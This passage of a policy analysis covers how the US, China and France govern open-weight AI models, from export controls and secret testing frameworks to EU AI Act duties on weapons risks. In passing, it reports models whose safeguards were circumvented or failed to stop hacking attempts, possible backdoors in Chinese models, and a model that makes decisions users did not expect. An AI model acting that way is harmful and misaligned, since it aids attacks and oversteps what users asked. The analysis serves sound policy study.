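Ten days after the order, the government used compulsion anyway. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Reuters (2026), which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models.

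Anthropic could not check the nationality of every user at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Later, after his department reassessed the risk, he withdrew the controls completely in an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

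The directive's legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators did not think it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

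The episode does show that the government can stop public use of a closed model when it is worried enough. One letter to Anthropic ended all public use of two products. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same letter would have had no effect on the copies, and the exemption for published material would have made it doubtful that the department had the authority to send it.

### Kimi K3 and the argument over Chinese models

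In July Moonshot published Kimi K3, which was cheap and almost as good as the leading American models. Some officials wanted to restrict it. They had been here before, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. In 2025 parts of the administration had considered several measures:

- adding Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need special licences to receive American technology;
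- an official warning from the NSA and the White House's cyber office;
- an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- rules against Chinese open models under the department's powers over supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had stopped all of them. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and the faction worried about national security had become more vocal.

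David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, replied publicly that the leading closed labs were already a duopoly by revenue and "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources claimed that leading labs or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, and OpenAI signed the July letter. His denial and the signature make a joint campaign by the two companies harder to believe, although a company can support open models in a letter and still benefit from rules that burden them.

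Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials back open-weight models in general but accuse Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for such theft. Officials objected to how Moonshot made its model, and they could have made the same complaint about a closed model.

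Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate's intelligence committee, wanted to go further. In a letter to Lutnick of 29 July, Cotton (2026) proposed a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. He worried that these models might contain backdoors and that they produced less secure code for American users. But Cotton, one of the strongest critics of Chinese open models, also urged the government to "actively nurture an open AI ecosystem in the U.S."

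The measures that followed have been partial. In June the Pentagon had already put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, which keeps it out of defence contracts (Tang, 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding*). The same month, to avoid friction with Beijing, the administration held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, although an interagency panel had approved the additions (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). The restriction on DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement came in October. In November the Commerce Department added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore to the Entity List, but over restricted chips, not models. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary diverted any chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

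These measures would do little to prevent weapons assistance. A procurement ban protects the government's own software. The Entity List mainly limits what Americans may send to a listed company, so it is poorly suited to stopping people from downloading a model that the company has given away. Neither would hinder a would-be weapon maker who already has the files. The American debate on Chinese models has mostly been about espionage, theft and market share.

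### The August framework and the position in December

On 4 August, officials previewed the framework required by the June order at a White House meeting with AI companies. They did not publish it, so public accounts rely on people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either criterion. The framework excluded open models and stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports in Chinese, added that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would undergo the tests.

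The exclusion looked temporary almost immediately. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the same meeting had told the companies they were considering an extension to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the best closed ones.

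No public document confirms that this has happened. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. It was also secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. As of early December 2026, the last detailed reports describe a framework that leaves out open models and an intention to include the strongest of them.

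Some defend the secrecy because a published hacking benchmark would help developers train for the test and might give attackers ideas. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that even American allies would have to guess how the administration meant to carry out its policy. This is a practical problem for governments that want assurance about open-weight models, because they can't get it from a document they aren't allowed to read.

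Calling open-weight AI a "national priority" also overstates the record. In August the White House listed 15 technologies critical to national security, and open-weight AI was not among them (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Industry is still asking for reassurance. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). But in a July letter, the same group had accepted that Congress should adopt narrow safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security (BSA, 2026).

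| Measure | Open-weight models | Biological and chemical risks |
|---|---|---|
| Export regulations | Generally do not apply to published material | No exception for weights that could help weapon makers |
| AI Action Plan's evaluations (July 2025) | Can include them, with no duty to submit a model | Included |
| AI Action Plan's DNA screening (July 2025) | Works whichever model a buyer used | Biological only |
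| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Not mentioned separately | Not mentioned |
| Directive on Mythos and Fable (June 2026, withdrawn) | Two closed models only | Reported concern was hacking and military intelligence |
| August framework (unpublished) | Reportedly excluded, with plans to add the strongest | Unclear, but reports describe cyber tests |
| Procurement restriction on DeepSeek (October 2026) | DeepSeek's models only | Not aimed at them |

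### Who tests for biological and chemical risks

The federal review under the June order covers only hacking, according to the order's text, and the White House had recent reasons to concentrate on it. According to Mitchell, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models over five days in July. The phrase "national security risks" in the reported August definition might be broad enough to include weapons, but the NSA, which runs the benchmark, has to measure cyber ability. If open models join the framework, the government will learn how well they break into computers, but not necessarily whether they help anyone make a nerve agent.

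The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for testing AI models for weapons risks. It is a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed by the Trump administration in June 2025. Under the AGORA text of the Action Plan, CAISI leads the evaluation of frontier systems for national security risks, working with agencies that have weapons expertise. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors and alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and brings other agencies together to share methods.

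CAISI has no power to demand a model or to stop a release. It needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed American model, or an open one before publication. Once an open model is published, CAISI can download the weights and test them as thoroughly as it likes without permission, which is how it can examine Chinese models. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Kimi K3 that covered cyber capabilities. By testing a model after publication, CAISI can still warn DNA suppliers, police and hospitals about a new danger, but it can't change the decision to publish.

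The June order gives CAISI almost no role. It names the director of CAISI's parent agency among the officials to consult, and lets the NSA decide which models are covered. The United States therefore has a formal but voluntary review, backed by the president's authority, that checks models for hacking skills. CAISI, whose mandate covers weapons, runs separate voluntary tests and has no formal role in deciding whether a model is released.

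California has gone further on paper. A 2025 state law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The law covers both open and closed models but does not forbid their release. In its July letter, the Business Software Alliance asked Congress for a single national standard that would override state laws, which would again leave rules on weapons assistance to the federal government.

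### Why control closed models and not open ones?

For a few weeks in June, foreign customers needed an American licence to use Fable 5, while anyone in the world could download the best Chinese models. The simplest defence of this is that the closed models were more capable, and a government that can act on only a few systems should begin with the strongest. CAISI and its British partner found Kimi K3 well behind the best models at hacking.

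That defence will stop holding as open models improve. By Raschka's count, no publicly available closed model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before September. The open models now on Hugging Face therefore outscore Fable 5, which the Commerce Department restricted in June, on general ability. Open models are further behind on hacking, which was the department's worry, but if they lag by six to seven months, they would match June's closed models around the turn of the year. It is hard to see why foreign access to that level of skill should cause no concern in January if it justified an emergency order in June.

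Defenders of the policy answer that the government can restrict a model only while someone still controls access to it. Anthropic had servers it could switch off, but Moonshot is in Beijing and has already given its model away. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the August framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Another source said the framework works because American companies want to be in the government's good graces, and "China doesn't care about that."

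This is true of Chinese releases and of any model that is already public, but not of an American company that is about to publish. Until Amazon or Meta uploads its weights, it controls them as fully as Anthropic controls its own, and the US government could make a request of it just as easily. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For American open models, the obvious chokepoint is the period just before publication, which the exclusion reported in August left uncovered.

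Sacks's fear of a duopoly is a stronger argument against some rules than others. A ban on open models would help the closed labs, and so would a licence that only a rich company could afford to apply for. A weapons test that CAISI carries out at public expense would take a small developer some time but little money. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If so, that fear is more a reason to keep tests cheap and quick than to do without them.

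The worry about losing ground to China is harder to answer. By Raschka's count, the best American open model, Ergo, already trailed the closed leaders by 84 days more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did. A month of review before each American release could widen that gap, unless the government tested each model while the developer was still preparing the launch. Customers who grew tired of waiting would switch to models that Washington can't influence, and the total amount of dangerous help available in the world might not fall. But the United States would at least know what its own companies were adding to it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, made the opposite complaint to Axios, that leaving open models out of the framework could itself help Chinese open-source companies.

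The exclusion also gives developers an incentive to publish the weights of a worrying model. Doing so could avoid the 30-day review, but it is the only kind of release that nobody can undo. Few companies would give away a product worth billions just to escape a month of government tests. But Amazon, Meta and Nvidia publish weights for business reasons, and the exclusion removes the main formal occasion for the federal government to examine their models before release.

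## China: open models under state supervision

The Chinese government has far more power over its AI companies than the US government has over Amazon or Meta, and it has let them keep publishing their models. Its officials describe open-source AI as something to share with poorer countries and say that the state must keep it safe. But no public Chinese rule requires a company to test whether a model can help someone make weapons before releasing its weights.

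### Sharing AI with developing countries

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, is the fullest statement of Beijing's position. It calls AI "an international public good" and asks leading countries to help the Global South with data centres, joint laboratories and training. According to the plan, cross-border open-source communities would make it cheaper for newcomers to start and keep countries from paying for the same work twice. The plan supports the free flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources", which leaves room for restrictions.

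On safety, the plan proposes risk assessments, a testing system, "categorized and tiered management" and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. It does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its main proposal against misuse is a system for tracing AI services, which a company can apply to its own servers but not to copies of its model on other people's computers.

A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, made open source part of AI Plus, a programme to spread AI throughout the economy. It encouraged universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and lecturers' records, and told officials to help build projects with international influence. In its October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for carrying out AI Plus in full and improving laws and ethical rules on AI.

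At the next World AI Conference, on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told his audience to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". This was part of the first of his four points. The second was about "security and controllability", and he ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. Since 2014 Xi has described development and security as depending on each other. Some foreign observers concluded from the speech that China had decided in favour of open weights, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government wants both development and security and has not decided how to balance them.

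On the same day, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. The National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation that included open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Some Chinese scholars openly discuss what China gains by releasing open models. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, expects countries that adopt them to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it" (translated by Cheung and Wang, 2026, in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). An analysis in Lawfare compares the models to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia, which needed years and a rival supplier to regain some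 control over its own network. The comparison doesn't fully fit open weights, because nobody can take back a model that a country has already downloaded. Lawfare's answer is that weights are useless without other technology, much of which would also be Chinese.

### Why open weights suit Beijing

China is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country had 5% as much as the United States and was two years behind as a result. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies put $350 billion or more into AI, and China's biggest put in less than $40 billion. By publishing models, Chinese companies get developers elsewhere to improve them for free. Publishing the weights also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can use them to tune their hardware to the model.

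Cheung and Wang add a security argument similar to the American one about sensitive data. A ministry, bank or army that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret material, and no foreign supplier can switch it off.

The companies have commercial reasons as well. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told an interviewer that DeepSeek's success had changed its leadership's mind about closed models. Publishing made a company famous, and some of the people who heard of it then paid for its services. It was also the only way into the American market, where "people just don't accept your API" if the supplier is Chinese. (An API is a connection through which customers' software uses a hosted model.)

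All this explains why the government would be reluctant to restrict releases, but it has little to do with whether a release could help someone make a weapon. An engineer at Z.ai came closest to addressing this, telling Cheung and Wang that few people have the computers to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that has them, the United States, already has better models. That may be true of large hacking campaigns, but someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only one copy for a few weeks and can rent the machines. The engineer was also talking about threats to China, whereas the weapons treaties are meant to protect everyone.

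### What the state has given the developers

The USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the country's AI industry as "backed by sustained state support" in *Two Loops* (2026). This support is easy to document for the industry as a whole. In January 2025 the state set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, and cities such as Shanghai give companies vouchers for computing power. It is much harder to show what any one developer received, since a company that qualified for vouchers may never have claimed them.

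DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. The documented state support for DeepSeek is mostly political. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs the following month, and local governments soon began using DeepSeek's models in public services. This gave the company excellent publicity but not necessarily revenue, since governments can download the weights for free.

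Alibaba develops Qwen within a large, profitable business that includes cloud services. Some of its customers are public bodies, so state contracts may indirectly fund part of Qwen, though this is an inference. Moonshot's best-known backers include Alibaba and Tencent. The Beijing city government promoted Moonshot's model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, which is an endorsement, though not a subsidy.

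Z.ai is the clearest case of public investment. In 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought stakes in it.

A company's release of model weights would probably count as an act of the Chinese state if officials had instructed the company to publish them, but not if they had only provided funding or praise. There is no public evidence that officials instructed DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot to publish, and the companies' own reasons are enough to explain their releases. However, Chinese officials often guide companies in private meetings, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a suggestion from an order.

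### What a developer must do before publishing

China's most explicit official text on AI and weapons is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework warns that models learn basic knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from their training data, and that extremists and terrorists could exploit this knowledge if developers don't control it. It advises developers to remove such sensitive material before training. It also says that open release creates risks, because flaws in a published model pass to models built on it and criminals can more easily train malicious versions.

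The framework is only guidance, with no capability threshold or penalties. But like the American Action Plan, it would make it hard for the government to say later that it had no warning.

The binding rules mainly cover services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow interim measures. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. The measures exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public. Uploading model weights to Hugging Face is hard to describe as offering such a service, so the registration rule probably doesn't apply to releasing weights alone.

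Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all run services in China, so regulators have probably seen some version of most of their models. But the assessment was designed for dangers other than weapons, especially forbidden political content. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. That pass mark is reasonable for offensive remarks but too low for help with nerve agents, because a few good answers could be enough for an attacker. The standard includes an instruction to pay attention to biological and chemical weapons, but no test for them. Developers are also not required to test the model with its safety training removed.

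In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies added rules on ethics reviews. Institutions first review their own work, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Outside experts must also review models that could sway public opinion or mobilise society, and highly autonomous decision-making systems, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). Projects that already have regulatory approval in the relevant field can skip the expert review. A large language model might well need expert review because of its effect on public opinion rather than its knowledge of pathogens.

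China has no general AI law that would fill the gap. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that a new statutory article directs the state to support innovation and strengthen risk prevention but creates no detailed duties for companies. The legislature has had an AI law on its work plans for two years but has not published a draft.

Voluntary promises go further on weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), pledged through an industry alliance to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. They didn't say how dangerous a model would have to be before they withheld it. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI proposed a framework for deciding this. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which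 the risk is intolerable and the developer should suspend deployment or development. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. The framework is the closest thing China has to a capability threshold, but developers are not obliged to use it.

| Chinese measure | Binding? | Applies to a bare release of weights? | Weapons assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | No | Yes, as advice | Named as a risk, with no threshold |
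| Registration of public AI services (since August 2023) | Yes | Probably not | Minor part of the technical standard |
| Ethics review (April 2026) | Yes | Possibly, since it covers research | Not a reported trigger for expert review |
| Industry pledges (December 2024) | No | Yes, as part of a general promise to test | No stated limit |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework (July 2025) | No | Yes, for developers who adopt it | Red lines for biological and chemical threats |

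Several Chinese lawyers want stricter rules. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation, according to Cheung and Wang. Companies could publish ordinary models after a simple filing. Frontier models would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls, and technology bearing on national security would normally stay closed. The legal scholar Huang Li has proposed barring developers from publishing a model's weights if people could use them to work out how to synthesise the components of a biological or chemical weapon. Someone would still have to decide how useful the model's help must be for the ban to apply.

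### The release of Kimi K3

Some officials were already considering limits before Kimi K3 came out. In early July the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank citing Reuters. Moonshot was not among the companies named.

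On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised to release the weights by 27 July. For those eleven days, people could test the model while Moonshot could still decide to withhold the weights, and British and American government testers studied its hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published on 23 July, reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot published the weights four days later, as planned.

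Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a model card that describes the product for people who download it, reports dozens of scores in reasoning, coding, office work and vision. None measures whether the model can help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or how well its safety training survives further training by users.

One footnote touches on safety. Moonshot's in-house coding test included some cybersecurity tasks, so the company disclosed how often American models refused them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused one and switched to a fallback on 13 others. These figures help readers judge whether the comparison was fair, since a refusal lowers a model's score. Moonshot gave no refusal figure for Kimi K3.

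Moonshot AI released a technical report with the weights, having said at the launch that it would give details of the architecture, training and evaluations. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) recounts that the company also admitted that the model can be too proactive when a request is ambiguous, making decisions the user did not expect. This is useful to businesses, but it doesn't help anyone judge the risk that someone would use the model to make a weapon.

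Chinese officials may have known more than Moonshot published. Webster is confident that they could have stopped the release, by legal or other means, and concludes that they did not consider it an unacceptable risk. That seems right, but the release does not show whether they reached this view after careful tests for weapons assistance or without thinking about weapons at all.

Webster offers several explanations for Chinese officials' patience with open models. Officials probably don't fear that dissidents will use the models to organise, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many people online in China. They may accept some extra risk of hacking because Chinese systems were already vulnerable to foreign states. Webster thinks leaders could change their minds if someone demonstrated, especially in a laboratory, that a model can help make biological or chemical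 agents. Even then, they might prefer filtering training data and improving refusals to banning the publication of model weights.

Several Chinese experts also told Webster that American labs, being ahead, will probably run into any extraordinary danger first, so Beijing could stop the next Chinese release in time. This is partly reasonable, and a state that watched foreign test results closely would be making a real effort. But the warning might not be public. If an American lab's private tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a virus, the lab might fix the problem and publish few details. The most generally capable model also might not be the first one to be dangerous in biology.

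Moonshot's cuts to the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed suggest that some Chinese companies have become more careful since July. Safety may not be the only motive. When Alibaba kept an earlier Qwen model closed, Webster thought the most likely reason was that the company wanted to sell cloud services.

### The October export controls

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue that limits what Chinese companies may export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the ministries' announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026).

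The catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export and restricted ones that they need a licence to export. Of the 40 additions, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. The ministries would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

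The draft deals with hacking directly. The announcement's only obvious reference to biological danger is to technology involving pathogenic microorganisms, which is listed under biomedicine, not AI. Chinese officials and analysts have mostly explained the changes as a way to keep valuable technology at home. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called them routine and not aimed at any country. The ministry has also mentioned preventing misuse.

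Two provisions in the draft would ease the controls on open models. Technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers, would be exempt. American export rules have a similar exemption. Companies would also get a simplified licence for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API.

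It is unclear whether the exemption covers new models. Kimi K3 is already public, but a new model becomes public, and available abroad, only when its developer uploads it. If such uploads needed no permission, there would be little reason to create a simplified licence for them. It therefore seems that a company would have to apply before publishing a restricted model, and would get an answer faster than other exporters.

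The draft would give officials a formal occasion to examine a model before its weights went online, which the reported American framework does not provide for open models. The CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. Open models remain available for now. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could be downloaded while the ministries were collecting comments, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November.

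The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue since. From the first day until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export a listed technology, including when they license it for use abroad. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced on 22 October that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

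Registration is much less than a safety review, and the announcement requires no test results. China's Ministry of Commerce mainly wants to know who is exporting the technology, who will receive it and in which country, what it is for and how much it will cost. For an open release, the recipient could be anyone in any country, and the price is zero. Registration does give the government a dated list of the releases it knew about, which would make it difficult for the government to claim later that a company had acted without its knowledge.

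### Does control make certification easier?

The Chinese government can stop any release, so it should find it easier than other governments to promise that no company will publish a dangerous model. It could order developers to start testing for weapons assistance next week, and they would do it. The White House, by contrast, has issued an executive order that rules out compulsory review of new models. A Chinese promise about future releases would therefore be more believable than an American one, at least as to whether the government could keep it.

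The same power also gives China a heavier duty, if the Bosnia judgment's reasoning that a state's duty to prevent genocide depends on its influence also applies to weapons. The United States can argue with some justification that Meta makes its own decisions. China could argue this only about companies it was unable to influence, and few of its leading AI labs are beyond its influence.

The state's control over companies also does not extend to weights they have already released, or to most of the more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives that people had uploaded to Hugging Face by March 2026.

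The stronger objection is that outsiders can see little of how Chinese officials make decisions. The public learned of the July meetings through Reuters, and of the first registrations through a social media account. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described its series on Chinese AI rules as an attempt to "reverse engineer" them. The US government also keeps secrets, including its August framework, but American companies, senators and customers argue with it in public, and one customer sued it over the directive on Anthropic's models. Such disputes bring out documents and inconvenient facts. China has fewer of them, and its government, which can order labs to test models, can also order them not to disclose the results.

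How much this matters depends on what the Chinese government wants to certify. If it announced that no Chinese company would publish a model above a stated level of ability, foreign governments could check by downloading and testing each new release. A claim that officials had taken reasonable care over Kimi K3 would be harder to accept, because it depends on what they knew and asked before 27 July, which outsiders can't learn from the weights.

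## France: backing Mistral under European Union law

France has one leading developer of large open-weight models, Mistral, and the European Union, rather than the French government, sets the most important rules for the company. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for developers of powerful AI models in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and order them to reduce a model's risks. Neither the United States nor China has a comparable binding rule on the weapons risks of published models. Yet Mistral has publicly disclosed less about those risks than most of its American competitors.

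### Dependence on foreign suppliers

France's case for Mistral starts from the fact that Europeans mostly use foreign AI. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, says that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worry that access to closed models "can be cut off". In June, the American directive on Mythos and Fable cut off access for Anthropic's European customers for nearly three weeks. Stock also distrusts Chinese models, because Beijing could restrict their export and a developer could adjust a model to leak a company's secrets.

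The EU has 5 to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. The Centre, a Brussels think tank, warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". It wants European governments to buy more from open-weight developers such as Mistral, but to allow openness only in proportion to demonstrated safety.

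France may also gain influence abroad. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) counted the published models that governments outside the United States and China were using to build their own. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 models the projects named, Mistral for 7 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5. The projects using Mistral included Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. But after February 2025, no new project counted that year chose Mistral, while Qwen gained one each quarter.

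All this is a good argument for having a European developer, but a weaker one for publishing its models' weights. A bank that fears losing access needs a copy of the weights on its own machines, and Mistral can supply one under a private contract, as it has done with unpublished models. Publication does help researchers and small firms, and it prevents any future owner of Mistral from withdrawing the model. But if a later model proved dangerous, Mistral could restrict the weights to known customers, and France would keep most of the independence it wants.

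### What the state has given Mistral

Bpifrance, the state investment bank, invested in Mistral's first funding round in 2023 and in later ones, including a €1.7 billion round in 2025 led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Mistral also had help with computing, and when it published its first model, Mistral 7B, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a partly EU-funded supercomputer in Italy. In 2025 Bpifrance joined Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia and an Emirati fund in a plan for a giant data-centre campus near Paris. Mistral trained its Large 4 model on its own cluster in France.

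The government is also a Mistral customer. France Travail, the public employment agency, works with the company, and in late 2025 France and Germany announced a plan for Mistral and the software company SAP to build AI for public administration. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving its services access to Mistral's models. Defence, including French contracts, brings in 10 to 15% of the company's revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He was talking about armies, but the remark also applies to open weights, because a company that publishes them doesn't control how they are used.

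In February 2025, just before hosting an international AI summit in Paris, President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

Of the three governments, France therefore has the clearest national champion. Its support doesn't make Mistral's releases acts of the French state, since Bpifrance is a minority shareholder and there is no public evidence that a ministry told the company to publish anything. But the government has influence as an investor, customer and patron, and could easily ask Mistral to test whether its next model can assist with weapons before releasing it. If a state's duty to prevent grows with its influence, France would struggle to justify not asking.

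### Lobbying over the AI Act

France tried to prevent binding rules for companies like Mistral. In November 2023, during EU negotiations on the Act's final text, France joined Germany and Italy in proposing that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral lobbied in the same direction. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of the company's advisers and early shareholders.

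The negotiators compromised that December by putting binding duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful, with lighter treatment for open-source releases. Macron complained within days that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent. Two months later Mistral launched its best model, the first Mistral Large, as a closed product available through Microsoft's cloud. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, having heard a great deal about protecting European open source.

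Mistral has since gone back to releasing its strongest model, currently Large 4, with open weights. Mistral Medium 3.5 also has open weights, under a modified MIT licence, according to the model card that ConductAtlas quotes. The company signed the July industry letter in favour of open weights.

### How the Act treats an open-weight model

The Act places more duties on developers of more powerful models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the basic duties apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Developers must document the model for regulators and the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

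EU law exempts open-source developers from the documentation requirements, on the reasoning that outsiders can already examine what they publish, but not from the copyright duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict commercial use. Large 4 would probably not qualify, because its licence stops being free once a user sells hosting of the model.

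The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk", according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act uses this term for dangers that could spread across the EU from the most capable models, and its preamble mentions models that make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Openness can spare a developer paperwork because the published files provide some of the same information, but publishing a model's weights doesn't make its knowledge of nerve agents less dangerous.

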